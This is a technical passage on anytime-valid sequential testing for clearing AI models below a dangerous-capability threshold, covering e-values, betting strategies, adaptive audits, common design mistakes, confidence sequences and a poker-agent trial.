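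The reply has two weaknesses. First, it assumes a suitable bet. With the fixed bet used here, the e-value grows in the long run only if the true rate is below about 14.5%. For a model at 15%, it tends to shrink as tasks accumulate, so the assessor would need a bet that adapts to the results. Second, "eventually" can be a long time. A model at 19% would need roughly 9,500 tasks even with the best possible bet. The burden of proof is therefore reasonable for a model well below the threshold but close to unworkable for one just under it. A regulator may not mind the difficulty for models just under the threshold much, since a model at 19% is hardly safer than one at 20%.

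### A null hypothesis about the next task

To test "the success rate is 20% or more" safely by betting, the null hypothesis has to be that at every task, given everything that has happened so far, the probability of success is at least 20%. It has to be conditional on the past because the proof of Ville's inequality needs each factor to have an expected value of at most 1 given the earlier results. For conditional hypotheses like this one, *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses* (2026) proves that for every e-process, some product of one-task bets does at least as well, so an assessor loses nothing by betting one task at a time.

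A marginal null hypothesis, by contrast, concerns the chance of success averaged over everything that might happen, including events that affect the whole run. Chettupalli and Dingari show how it fails in their exam, where a result of +1 means that the agent succeeded only with the skill, and −1 that it succeeded only without it. If one fair coin, tossed before the exam, decides whether every result is +1 or every result is −1, the average result is zero, so the skill is useless by the marginal standard. A bettor who makes a constant bet of 1/2 multiplies her money by 1.25 for each +1. If the coin makes every result +1, she has 1.25¹⁴ = 22.7 times her stake after 14 results, and the exam admits the skill. This error happens half the time, although the test is supposed to make it at most 5% of the time.

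The damage can be worse in a capability test. Suppose a model succeeds on every task when the test software works, but the software breaks in 80% of runs and the model then fails every task. Each task on its own has a 20% chance of success, but in 80% of runs the model fails the first 26 tasks and the assessor clears it.

Under the conditional null hypothesis, this clearance is not a statistical error. Once the model has failed the first task of a broken run, its chance of success on the next task is zero, so the e-value correctly indicates a rate below 20%. Chettupalli and Dingari therefore describe their certificates as statements about the agent as it was served during the exam. No choice of null hypothesis can establish whether the test got the model to perform at its best.

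The two versions of the hypothesis coincide under a careful design. Chettupalli and Dingari require random tasks that nobody can predict before the exam, no repeated tasks, and no memory or caching carried over between tasks. The assessor must also read the results in the order she drew the tasks, not the order they finish. If the model fails quickly and succeeds slowly, the first results will be failures, and the e-value could pass 20 before any success arrives.

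Random drawing also matters because the conditional hypothesis says that every task has at least a 20% chance of success, so rejecting it shows only that some tasks had less. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the example of a weather forecaster who is worse than a rival on most days but slightly better on Sundays. A powerful test will reject the claim that this forecaster is never better, even though the rival is better overall. An assessor could make the same mistake by alternating two kinds of task, one on which the model always fails and one on which it succeeds 80% of the time. The average success rate is 40%, but if she bets only on the first kind, her money reaches 20 after 26 of those tasks. Drawing each task at random from the whole class prevents this, as long as she fixes her bet before she sees which task she has drawn. Where random drawing is impossible, *Comparing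 Sequential Forecasters* and *A unified framework for bandit multiple testing* (2021) give e-processes that test the average directly.

### Audits that hunt for failures

Many real audits deliberately avoid random sampling. Testers use the results so far to pick the next case where they expect trouble, so their results can't support a claim about average performance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) examines what such an audit can establish. The paper deals with quality control, where a high score is good, and defines a failure mode as a subgroup of inputs, making up at least a minimum share of the total, on which the system's average score falls below a target. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the counterpart would be a group of tasks on which the model succeeds too often.

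They set up two null hypotheses. The "model's null" is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it means that the audit has found one. The "auditor's null" is that, within a budget of m cases, the auditor's strategy will settle on failing subgroups and choose only those from then on. Rejecting it means that the system has passed this audit. If an audit tested only the model's null, a developer could avoid a finding by stopping early, as described above. The auditor's null puts the burden of proof back on the system, which passes only if the data reject the presumption that the auditor will succeed.

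The two hypotheses are not opposites, since a failure mode may exist that the auditor never finds. Zhou and colleagues prove that they become opposites as the budget grows without limit if the auditor's strategy is "asymptotically consistent", meaning that whenever a failure mode exists, the subgroups the auditor picks eventually score below the target. Drawing cases at random and fitting a model that predicts the score can meet this condition. In that limit, passing the audit would show that the system has no failure mode.

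They also prove that no valid test of the auditor's null is useful before case m. Until then, the data look the same whether the auditor is about to find a failure mode or never will, so any test has at most an α chance of correctly passing the system. The assessor therefore updates the e-value against the model's null from the first case and starts the e-value against the auditor's null at case m. She doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because the two nulls can't both be true.

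For the model's null they compare four e-processes:

- The simplest is a likelihood ratio of a fixed score below the target against the target itself, like the bet in the running example.
- A second version replaces the fixed score with an estimate from the earlier results.
- The other two apply a changepoint method to each of these. They split the stake among bets that start at different cases, because an auditor may need a while to find a failure mode and would otherwise lose money while learning.

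Zhou and colleagues tried these on three datasets at the 5% significance level. They defined a failure mode as a subgroup making up at least 5% of inputs, and set the budget m to 40.

| | Science questions | Clinical notes | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 448 questions from the GPQA benchmark | 81 notes, 28 kinds of information extracted from each | 11,788 images of 200 species |
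| Correctness scores | Simulated | From human annotation | Simulated |
| Target accuracy | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| Weak area | Chemistry, between 25% and 77% accurate | 11 of the 28 kinds | 18 black species |
| Most cases per audit | 250 | 400 | 250 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 40 | 40 |

The adaptive auditor retrains a small set of neural networks after every result to predict where the system will do badly, and samples there. With this auditor, the e-process that combined estimated scores with the changepoint method detected failure modes most often. On the science questions, adaptive auditing did much better than strategies fixed in advance, such as sampling evenly from every subject and level. An "oracle" that knew where the failure mode was could finish in 15 to 25 cases. When the simulated system had no failure mode, no method reported one, and all of them passed the system at high rates. Results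 were similar with budgets of 10 and 70.

The clinical notes are the most realistic test, because the scores come from a working language-model system that extracts facts about patients' housing, substance use and other social circumstances. Its overall agreement with human annotators was 88%, above the target, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories of information. The auditor was not given each case's category, but it still learned to sample more often from the categories where the system was weak. The correlation between its sampling rate for a category and the system's accuracy on that category was −0.84.

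A pass is much weaker evidence than a detected failure. In the science experiment, audits with a fixed strategy frequently passed systems that had a failure mode. Zhou and colleagues call these passes mathematically correct, because the systems did pass those audits, but warn that readers may mistake them for evidence of robustness. When a failure mode exists and the auditor can't find it, both null hypotheses are false, so a pass does not count as an error. The 5% guarantee therefore does not limit how often a poor auditor passes a flawed system. Rejecting the auditor's null shows only that at least one subgroup chosen from case m onwards met the target.

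A good auditor also takes longer to pass a sound system. The adaptive auditors needed substantially more cases to do so than the fixed strategies did, because they kept finding the system's weakest areas. A developer who chooses the auditor therefore has a reason to prefer a bad one. If the auditor has to invent test cases because no real data exist yet, a pass applies only to the mix of cases it generated. All the auditors in these experiments were automated, so the method remains untested with human red-teamers. A regulator could reasonably act on a failure such an audit finds, but should not accept a pass as clearance without separate evidence that the auditor finds failures when they exist.

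## Building the test for a capability threshold

To build a test of the 20% threshold, the assessor also needs a planning rate, which is her guess at the success rate of a model worth clearing. The running example uses 10%. The 5% limit on false clearances holds even if this guess is badly wrong, but a bad guess can delay clearance or even prevent a model below the threshold from ever being cleared.

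### The running e-value

In the betting game, a planning rate of 10% means that each failure multiplies the e-value by 1.125 and each success multiplies it by 0.5. If the first four results are failure, failure, success and failure, the e-value goes to 1.13, 1.27, 0.63 and then 0.71. It takes nearly six failures to make up for one success.

If the true success rate is p, the average factor is

(1 − p) × 1.125 + p × 0.5 = 1.125 − 0.625p.

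This is at most 1 at every rate of 20% or more, as a valid bet requires.

After n tasks with s successes, the e-value is 1.125ⁿ⁻ˢ × 0.5ˢ. It is at least 20 if the model succeeds on none of the first 26 tasks, at most 3 of the first 50, at most 10 of the first 100 or at most 25 of the first 200. The assessor could print these limits in advance and apply the test by hand.

The growth rate shows how long clearance is likely to take. Each failure adds 0.118 to the logarithm of the e-value and each success subtracts 0.693, so at a true success rate of 10% the growth rate is 0.9 × 0.118 − 0.1 × 0.693, or about 0.037 per task. Clearance requires an e-value of 20, whose logarithm is about 3.0, so it takes about 82 tasks on average.

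### Stakes and graded scores

The same test can be written as a bet. Let X be 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The factor for each task is then

1 + λ(0.20 − X), with λ = 0.625.

λ is the size of the stake. At λ = 0, the bettor's money never changes. At λ = 1.25, the largest stake allowed, she loses all her money after one success. On tasks with only two outcomes, each stake corresponds to a planning rate q through λ = (0.20 − q)/0.16, so choosing one determines the other.

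This form also works for partial credit, where each task has several stages and X is the fraction that the model completes. The null hypothesis is now that the expected score on each task, given the past, is at least 0.20. A score of 0.5 multiplies the e-value by 0.81, a score of 0.20 leaves it unchanged, and a score of 0 still multiplies it by 1.125. Because the factor is linear in X, its average depends only on the average score, so the test doesn't require a probability for every possible score, as a likelihood ratio would.

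Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2022) prove in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* that every test martingale is a product of factors from this family of bets, with a stake that may change from task to task. The result assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1 and that their expected value given the past is fixed.

Graded scores can shorten a test considerably. If a model scores exactly 0.10 on every task, each factor is 1.0625 and the e-value passes 20 at task 50. If a model instead scores 1 on 10% of tasks and 0 on the rest, its average is the same but the test takes about 82 tasks. Steady scores also make larger stakes safe. With a stake close to the limit of 1.25, the test of the steady model would take only about 26 tasks.

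Partial credit, however, changes what the test measures. A model that completes half the stages of every task but never finishes one has a success rate of 0% and an average score of 50%. The regulator has to decide which of these two measures matters before setting the threshold at 0.20.

### Why the logarithm replaces power

Maximizing the bettor's expected money is a poor way to choose the stake. For a model with a true success rate of 10%, it leads her to choose the largest allowed stake, 1.25. Each failure then multiplies her money by 1.25, and the first success takes all of it. Her expected money grows by 12.5% per task, but she reaches 20 only if the model fails the first 14 tasks, which happens 23% of the time. In the other 77% of runs she goes bankrupt, and no later result can help her.

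Maximising power at a fixed sample size creates a similar problem. The ordinary 100-task test becomes an e-value if it pays 20 times the stake for 13 or fewer successes and nothing otherwise. If a model scores 14, the bettor has nothing left to stake on a second batch of tasks, so that batch can't add evidence whatever its results. *Safe Testing* (Grünwald, de Heide and Koolen, 2024) compares a bet that can pay zero to losing all one's money in the first round at a roulette table.

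The usual solution is to maximise the expected logarithm of the money. This rules out any bet that risks bankruptcy when the null hypothesis is false, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Over many independent tasks, the law of large numbers also implies that the logarithm of the money will be close to the number of tasks times the growth rate, so the bet with the highest growth rate eventually makes more money than the others. Gamblers and investors know this as the Kelly criterion, and Ramdas and colleagues trace it to work by Kelly in 1956 and Breiman in 1961.

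*Hypothesis testing with e-values* shows that only rankings by expected logarithm meet two requirements for ranking e-values. First, the ranking must not change when an earlier study has already multiplied the money by some constant. Second, if repeating the lower-ranked e-value endlessly is sure to lead to rejection, the same must be true of the higher-ranked one.

For a single null rate and a single alternative, the bet with the highest growth rate is the likelihood ratio between them. At a true rate of 10%, that bet has factors of 1.125 and 0.5, and no valid bet grows faster than 0.037 per task. A bettor who plans for the wrong rate loses growth equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her planning rate from the true one. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is zero only when the two rates agree.

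The developer's model may have a success rate below 10%. Grünwald and his coauthors propose choosing the e-value with the highest worst-case growth rate, which they call GROW. If the alternative is "10% or less", the worst case is exactly 10%, and they prove that for problems of this kind the best choice is the likelihood ratio between the two boundary rates. The bet in the running example is therefore the GROW bet for clearing models at 10% or below. It grows at 0.037 per task if the true rate is 10% and at 0.077 if it is 5%.

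GROW needs a gap between the two hypotheses. If the alternative were "anything below 20%", it would include rates so close to 20% that no bet could be sure of growing, and the best worst-case bet would be to stake nothing. Designers of medical trials solve the same problem by specifying the smallest effect that matters to patients. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* criticises GROW as pessimistic, because a bet designed for the hardest case doesn't speed up enough when the case is easy. A model that never succeeds needs 26 tasks to be cleared with this bet, but would need only 14 with a bet that has nearly the maximum stake. Grünwald and colleagues offer a variant, REGROW, which minimises the largest shortfall from the growth that a bettor who knew the true rate could achieve.

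### When the planning rate is wrong

The bet planned for 10% stakes too much if the model's true success rate is 15%, so the e-value tends to shrink over a long run. Its logarithm changes by an average of 0.85 × 0.118 − 0.15 × 0.693 per task, or about −0.004. The expected e-value still rises by about 3% per task, because a few lucky runs reach very large values. The e-value reaches 20 at some point in about three runs out of four, often after hundreds of tasks. In the remaining quarter, the assessor never clears the model, however long she tests it.

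A bet planned for 15% has factors of 0.85/0.8 = 1.0625 for a failure and 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 for a success. At a true rate of 15%, it grows at 0.0084 per task and needs about 360 tasks. At a true rate of 10%, it needs 116 tasks, 34 more than the 82 needed by the bet planned for 10%. But that more aggressive bet may fail to clear a model whose true rate is 15%. A developer that is unsure of the rate and can run more tasks should therefore prefer a planning rate nearer the threshold.

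The assessor can also hedge by splitting her $1 into two accounts of 50 cents, betting one as if the rate were 10% and the other as if it were 15%, and reporting the total. Statisticians call this a mixture. The total is a valid running e-value because the average of two test martingales is also a test martingale.

Hedging delays the result only slightly. The total is always at least half of what the better bet would have made with the full dollar, so its logarithm is lower by at most log 2, or 0.69. At a growth rate of 0.037 per task, making up that difference takes at most about 19 tasks. The table shows when each e-value reaches 20 if successes arrive exactly in proportion to the true rate.

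| True success rate | Planned for 5% | Planned for 10% | Planned for 15% | Half on 10%, half on 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 32 tasks | 39 | 69 | 45 |
| 10% | 187 | 82 | 116 | 92 |
| 15% | Never | Never | 358 | 440 |

At a true rate of 10%, the test actually needs about 10 extra tasks, since the other account makes some money too. The assessor has to keep the accounts separate, because pooling the money and splitting it evenly again before every task would amount to a single bet planned for 12.5%.

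She could also avoid guessing a planning rate by spreading her dollar evenly over every rate from 0 to 20%. With 10 successes in 100 tasks, this mixture gives an e-value of about 15, compared with 39 for the bet planned for 10%. The mixture will eventually clear any model whose true success rate is below 20%.

### Learning the bet from data

The assessor can estimate the rate as she goes and plan each bet for the latest estimate, instead of spreading money over many rates. Suppose the model has 4 successes in its first 30 tasks. Adding half a success and one task, a small correction that Waudby-Smith and Ramdas use, gives an estimate of 4.5/31, or 14.5%. The stake for task 31 is then (0.20 − 0.145)/0.16 = 0.34, so a failure multiplies her money by 1.07 and a success multiplies it by 0.73. When the estimate is 20% or higher, she stakes nothing.

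Without the correction, a failure on the first task would give an estimated success rate of zero and a stake of 1.25, and the first success would then bankrupt her. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas also cap the stake, usually at a half or three quarters of the maximum. Half the maximum here is 0.625, the same as the stake planned for a 10% success rate. For graded scores, they recommend estimating the variance from earlier results and staking more when scores vary less.

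Both mixtures and learned bets can approach the growth rate of a bettor who knows the true rate, under fairly weak conditions. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* illustrates this with 1,000 simulated runs of 500 normally distributed observations each. The true mean was 0.3, and the null hypothesis was a mean of zero. A fixed bet planned for a mean of 0.1 and bets planned for a random mean each time both grew much more slowly than the ideal bet. The mixture and the two learned bets started behind the ideal bet but eventually grew at the same rate.

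The information can also come from earlier models. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, study how to estimate a new language model's average score on a fixed set of questions. They use earlier models' answers to predict the new model's chance of answering each question correctly, and base their bets on these predictions. Their error guarantee holds even if the predictions are wrong, but wrong predictions slow the accumulation of evidence, more so for likelihood-ratio bets than for bets of the form 1 + λ(average − score).

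They also tried using the predictions to choose which questions to ask. Their betting method has to correct for unequal chances of selection, and it must use smaller stakes if some questions are very unlikely to be chosen. In their experiments on synthetic data, picking questions uniformly at random sometimes beat the more elaborate rules. For a capability test, this suggests using the results of a developer's earlier models to set the stakes but still drawing the questions uniformly at random.

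### Null hypotheses with several unknowns

The null hypothesis for the 20% threshold is easy to test because one bet is valid for every rate it includes. A regulator might also ask whether a safeguard changes the success rate. The null hypothesis is then that the rates with and without the safeguard are equal, whatever their common value. A likelihood ratio against a common rate of 20% may not be an e-value if the common rate is 30%.

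Universal inference, the method of Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan, deals with this by using the distribution in the null hypothesis that best fits the results. It divides the probability of the results under predictions made before seeing them by their probability under that distribution. Suppose the assessor predicts success rates of 10% with the safeguard and 40% without it, runs 50 tasks each way, and sees 8 and 22 successes. The best-fitting common rate is 30%, and the ratio is 44.

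The ratio is a valid e-value because the best-fitting common rate makes the results at least as probable as the true common rate does. The ratio therefore can't exceed the likelihood ratio against the true rate, and that likelihood ratio is an e-value. The assessor may update the predictions after each result but has to recalculate the whole denominator every time.

Hindsight makes the method conservative. Grünwald and colleagues do better by finding the distribution in the null hypothesis closest to the alternative, a step called reverse information projection. With equal numbers of tasks in each group, that distribution has a common rate of 25%, halfway between the two predictions. Dividing by its probability for the same results gives an e-value of 83 instead of 44. But the projection can be hard to compute. Universal inference always gives an e-process, while Ramdas and colleagues note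 that the projection doesn't always give one, so an assessor may have to apply it to complete batches.

For the 20% threshold and a planning rate of 10%, when the observed success rate is below 20%, universal inference gives the same e-value as before because the best-fitting rate in the null hypothesis is 20%.

### Mistakes that invalidate the test

Planning for the wrong rate wastes tasks, but some other mistakes break the 5% bound. A common one is counting repeated attempts at the same task as separate results. Suppose an assessor gives the model five attempts at each task, and the model either always solves a task or never does. At a true rate of 20%, it fails all five attempts on 80% of tasks, and each of those tasks multiplies the e-value by 1.125⁵ ≈ 1.80. Six such tasks in a row are enough to clear the model. In 26% of tests, the first six tasks are all of this kind, so the test wrongly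 clears a model at the threshold at least that often.

The assessor can fix this by making one bet per task, with the fraction of the five attempts that succeed as the score. Two successes give a score of 0.4, which multiplies the e-value by 1 + 0.625 × (0.20 − 0.4) = 0.875. If the model's answers vary between attempts, averaging also reduces the spread of the scores and allows larger stakes. If the regulator cares whether any of the five attempts succeeds, the assessor can score the task 1 when at least one does, but the 20% threshold then applies to the share of tasks solved at least once, which is higher than the success rate per attempt.

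The order of tasks must also be random, for the reasons given in the last section. If the assessor draws from a fixed list without repeating any task, she can improve the bet as the list runs down. Suppose the list has 500 tasks and the null hypothesis is that the model would succeed on at least 100 of them. After 10 successes in the first 100 tasks, the null hypothesis requires at least 90 successes in the remaining 400, or 22.5%. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the assessor can replace 0.20 with 0.225 in the next bet and update the figure after each task. A failure at the same stake then multiplies her money by 1.14 instead of 1.125. The resulting clearance applies only to those 500 tasks, not to the wider class they came from.

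Because the assessor must fix each bet before its result, she also can't choose between bets afterwards. If she runs the 10% and 15% bets side by side and reports whichever did better, the limit on false clearances rises from 5% to 10%. Reporting their average keeps it at 5%. She can still design the bet for a new batch just before it starts, and Grünwald and colleagues point out that she can choose the batch size then too. A regulator can check that she fixed her bets in advance by requiring her to file the betting rule, as a formula or a short program, before each batch.

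Publishing the rule does not weaken the bound. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that their guarantee holds even if an adversary sees each bet before choosing how the next score is generated, as long as the score's expected value stays at the level stated in the null hypothesis. The same argument works if the expected value is higher.

### Software

The fixed bet in the running example needs only a spreadsheet. The betting module of confseq, an open-source Python package, implements the main algorithms of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas for graded scores, adaptive stakes and sampling without replacement. The R package safestats, available from the CRAN archive, covers standard designs such as the t-test.

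In *A Tutorial on Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ly, Boehm and colleagues use safestats to calculate how many observations a study needs for a desired power at a guessed effect size. They call these sample sizes non-binding, because the test stays valid if the researcher stops early, continues past the plan or has guessed the wrong effect. An assessor can similarly use the planning rate to agree a budget with the developer, and the result stays valid whether or not they keep to that budget.

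## Reporting results as a confidence sequence

An e-value of 39 is strong evidence that a model's success rate is below 20%, but it doesn't indicate how far below. The assessor can estimate that by using the same bets to compute a confidence sequence, which gives an interval for the true rate after each task.

### Coverage at every sample size

The guarantee of an ordinary 95% confidence interval covers one sample size. For any number of tasks n fixed in advance,

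P(the interval after n tasks contains the true rate) ≥ 95%.

A 95% confidence sequence moves "every n" inside the probability:

P(for every n, the interval after n tasks contains the true rate) ≥ 95%.

Suppose 100 assessors each test a model and update an ordinary 95% confidence interval after every task. At any one task, about five of the intervals miss the true rate, but which five can change from task to task. If testing goes on long enough, every assessor's interval will miss at some point. With 95% confidence sequences, on average no more than five of the 100 assessors ever have an interval that misses. Waudby-Smith, Arbour and colleagues (2021), in *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference*, simulated this comparison with 90% intervals on up to 10,000 observations. The share of runs in which the ordinary interval had missed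 at least once started at 10% and climbed quickly, while the share for the confidence sequence never passed 10%.

The guarantee also holds at a task number picked in hindsight. If a developer runs 1,000 tasks and then reports the interval computed after task 600 because it looks best, that interval is still valid. Ramdas, in *Game-theoretic statistics & sequential anytime-valid inference (SAVI)*, adds that the assessor may report the overlap of all the intervals so far, because if every interval contains the true rate, so does their overlap. Ordinary confidence intervals can't be combined this way because, over a long enough run, some of them are certain not to overlap.

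### Testing every candidate rate

To build a confidence sequence, the assessor plays a separate betting game against each candidate success rate, using the same task results in every game. After each task, she keeps the candidates against which her money is still below 20 and discards the rest.

Only one candidate is the true rate, so the confidence sequence is wrong only if the bettor's money in that candidate's game ever reaches 20. By Ville's inequality, the probability of this is at most 5%. The assessor therefore doesn't need to correct for playing infinitely many games.

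Only the upper limit matters for clearance. With a planning rate of 10%, the bet against "the success rate is m or more" multiplies the bettor's money by 0.9/(1 − m) for each failure and 0.1/m for each success, for every m above 10%. At m = 20%, these factors are 1.125 and 0.5. After 10 successes in 100 tasks, the bettor has 3.0 from the bet against 15%, 12 from the bet against 18%, 21 from the bet against 19% and 39 from the bet against 20%. The upper limit is 18.9%, the rate at which her money passes 20. An ordinary one-sided 95% limit for the same data is 16.4%, but it's valid only if the assessor set the number of tasks at 100 in advance.

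The upper limit can rise again if later tasks bring more successes. It is 19.9% after 8 successes in 81 tasks and 21.8% after 12 in 100, but the assessor may keep the lower figure. The upper limit also can't fall below the planning rate, because the bettor stakes nothing against candidate rates of 10% or less. An assessor who wants the limits to converge to the true rate needs mixed or learned bets in each game.

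### A formula for the width

Betting intervals usually need a computer to search through the candidates. A well-known alternative, which Herbert Robbins developed for normally distributed data, has a closed form. For observations with a variance of 1, the interval after n of them is the average plus or minus

√[ (2(nρ² + 1) / (n²ρ²)) × log(√(nρ² + 1) / α) ],

where ρ is a positive number chosen in advance.

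It comes from the same construction. Let S be the sum of the observations' deviations from a candidate mean. The likelihood ratio for a mean that is higher by λ is exp(λS − nλ²/2), which is a test martingale if the candidate is the true mean. The bettor doesn't know which λ to bet on, so she spreads her dollar over all of them, using a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation ρ. Averaging the likelihood ratios gives her

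exp(ρ²S² / (2(nρ² + 1))) / √(nρ² + 1).

Keeping the candidates for which this is below 1/α and solving for S gives the formula. This is why it's called the normal-mixture interval.

At n = 1,000, ρ² = 0.01 and α = 5%, nρ² is 10, and the half-width is √(0.0022 × log(3.317/0.05)) = √(0.0022 × 4.195), or about 0.096. An ordinary interval has a half-width of 1.96/√1,000, or 0.062, so the confidence sequence is about 55% wider. For capability scores, the assessor multiplies the half-width by the scores' standard deviation. With 150 successes in 1,000 tasks, the standard deviation is 0.357, so the confidence sequence gives 15% plus or minus 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the ordinary interval.

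The number ρ decides where the sequence is narrowest. A small ρ puts most of the money on means close to the candidate, and it takes a lot of data to tell such means apart. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give an approximate rule for making the interval as narrow as possible at a chosen sample size n*:

ρ² = (−2 log α + log(−2 log α + 1)) / n*.

At α = 5% this is about 7.9/n*, so ρ² = 0.01 suits a test of roughly 800 tasks. The table gives half-widths for a variance of 1.

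| Observations | Ordinary interval | Mixture, ρ² = 0.01 | Mixture tuned for 100,000 | Iterated-logarithm formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 2.7 | 0.399 |
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.096 | 0.283 | 0.130 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 0.033 | 0.038 | 0.042 |
| 100,000 | 0.0062 | 0.0114 | 0.0096 | 0.0135 |

Tuning for too large a sample widens the sequence more than tuning for too small a one. At 1,000 observations, a sequence tuned for 100,000 is about three times as wide as necessary, while one tuned for 100 has a half-width of 0.103, only slightly above the best possible. An assessor who is unsure how long the test will last should tune for the shorter end of the range she expects. She must choose ρ before seeing any results.

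The last column relates to a limit on how narrow any confidence sequence can become. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the average of n observations keeps returning to about √(2 log log n / n) standard deviations from the true mean, however long the run. No confidence sequence can shrink faster than that. The normal-mixture interval shrinks slightly more slowly, in proportion to √(log n / n). Other formulas do match the best rate, and *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) compares eight of them, the oldest from Darling and Robbins in 1967. The one in the table has a half-width of

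1.7 × √[ (log log(2n) + 0.72 log(10.4/α)) / n ].

The faster rate has little practical value here. All these sequences have the same 5% error allowance, so one that is narrower late in a run must be wider early on. *Closed-form empirical Bernstein confidence sequences for scalars and matrices* (2025) notes that iterated-logarithm bounds tend to be looser at achievable sample sizes. With the constants above, the formula becomes narrower than the mixture with ρ² = 0.01 only after about 80 million observations.

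### Exact and asymptotic sequences

The betting construction is exact, meaning that its 95% guarantee applies from the first task. This requires scores with known limits, such as 0 and 1, and an expected score that stays the same from task to task, whatever the earlier results.

The normal-mixture formula is exact for normal data with a known variance. Waudby-Smith and colleagues prove that with an estimated standard deviation it becomes an asymptotic confidence sequence for almost any independent data from a single distribution, even without known limits on the values. "Asymptotic" means that the ratio of its half-width to that of some exact confidence sequence approaches 1 as n grows, but this does not determine how large n has to be.

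For pass-or-fail tasks, the early intervals can be badly wrong. If a model fails the first task, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%. A model with a true success rate at the 20% threshold fails its first task 80% of the time, so an assessor who acted on that interval would clear it that often. Ignoring the interval until task 10 isn't enough, because such a model fails all of its first ten tasks 10.7% of the time, which alone is twice the permitted error.

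Asymptotic sequences are useful where no exact method can exist, for example in estimating a treatment's effect from patient records without a randomised trial. Exact methods do exist for a capability test with scores between 0 and 1, so an assessor has little reason to accept the weaker guarantee for a clearance decision. The asymptotic formula is still useful for planning.

### From limits to a decision

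With a threshold of 20%, the limits lead to the same three outcomes as the pair of bets described earlier:

- If the upper limit falls below 20%, the assessor clears the model.
- If the lower limit rises above 20%, she reports that the model exceeds the threshold.
- Otherwise she continues, or records the model as undecided when testing ends, and the default announced in advance applies.

After 10 successes in 100 tasks, the upper limit is 18.9%, low enough to clear the model. With 14 successes it would be 25.2%, which is too high. For the lower limit, the assessor can bet on a high success rate, such as 40%, against each lower candidate rate. If a model succeeds on 12 of its first 30 tasks, its lower limit is then 20.4%, so the model exceeds the threshold.

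Each of these limits uses the full 5% allowance, which is valid for a decision about one threshold, as it was for the two bets. Together they form only a 90% confidence sequence for the success rate, since either could be wrong. To publish a two-sided 95% range, an assessor has to give each limit 2.5% or use a two-sided construction like the normal mixture.

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to a language model's answers to a single prompt. It samples answers until the upper limit on the rate of unacceptable ones is at or below a permitted rate, or the lower limit is above it. However, its formula is unsuitable for reuse because the limits are slightly too narrow. When the true rate is 50%, they are certain to exclude it eventually.

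Unlike a single e-value, a confidence sequence can be compared with any threshold. An upper limit of 18.9% supports a claim that the rate is below 20% or 25%, but not below 15%. A regulator who changes the threshold after reading the report can use the same limit without correction.

### Why the report should lead with the bound

The most natural headline number for a report is the observed success rate, but it's biased if the results determined when testing stopped. Suppose the assessor stops after one task if the model fails it, and otherwise runs a second. A model with a true rate of 20% then has an observed rate of 0% with probability 0.8, 50% with probability 0.16 and 100% with probability 0.04, so its expected observed rate is only 12%. Across many such tests, total successes divided by total tasks would still be about 20%. The bias arises because averaging the observed rates gives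 a one-task test the same weight as a two-task test, and every one-task test ended in failure.

*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) shows that stopping when the average crosses an upper boundary always biases the average upward. A clearance test stops when successes are unusually rare, so its average is biased downward. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that when a test has a maximum sample size, the average is still biased towards the boundary, both overall and among the runs that cross it. Among runs that reach the maximum without crossing, it is biased away from the boundary. The measured success rate will therefore tend to be too low for a cleared model and too high for an undecided one.

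In the running example, the bet planned for 10% reaches 20 only if the observed success rate is below 14.5%, whatever the model's true rate. A model with a true rate of exactly 20% that is cleared by luck will therefore have a reported rate at least 5.5 points too low.

The upper limit doesn't have this problem, because its guarantee holds no matter when testing stops. For a model cleared after 8 successes in 81 tasks, the report should therefore first state that the success rate is below 19.9% at 95% confidence. The observed 9.9% can follow, with a note that testing stopped because of the results. A developer will probably prefer to quote the 9.9%, so the regulator may want to specify the order and wording.

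### A trial on poker agents

*AV-AIVAT* (Li, Chen and Huang, 2026) used confidence sequences to compare AI agents at heads-up no-limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker. Luck dominates individual hands, so a comparison needs many of them, and running a language-model agent costs $0.07 to $0.30 per hand. Stopping early can therefore save a lot of money.

Their method builds on AIVAT, an existing technique for removing luck from poker results. When cards are dealt or the tested agent chooses at random, and the probabilities are known, AIVAT compares the estimated value of what happened with the average over everything that could have happened. It then adjusts the hand's result by the difference. These adjustments average zero, so they don't change the expected winnings. Li and colleagues let the value estimates improve during the match, as long as the estimates used for each hand are learned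 only from earlier hands. Similarly, a bettor must fix a bet before seeing its result.

A simulation measured the harm from naive stopping using 71,439 adjusted results from 15 agent configurations, with each configuration's results shifted to average zero. It drew 2,000 comparisons of 5,000 hands each from these results. In each comparison, an evaluator checked an ordinary 95% interval after every hand from the 30th onwards and stopped when it first excluded zero. The evaluator wrongly found a difference in 1,227 of the 2,000 comparisons (61%), typically after 59 hands.

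Li and colleagues then computed confidence sequences at the same stopping points. An exact-type sequence included zero in all 1,227 cases and an asymptotic one in 1,226. When each sequence instead ran on its own for the full 5,000 hands, the exact type made no false claims, but the asymptotic one made 208. That is 10.4%, twice its nominal rate. (The exact-type result is only indicative, because its calculation took the largest result in each simulated comparison as the limit on possible results.)

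The asymptotic sequence could still detect real differences given enough hands. With a true advantage of 0.1 big blinds per hand (the big blind is a forced bet used as the unit of stakes), it detected the difference in 81% of comparisons, after a median of about 960 hands. At the point where the naive evaluator stopped, the sequence confirmed that difference only 1.4% of the time.

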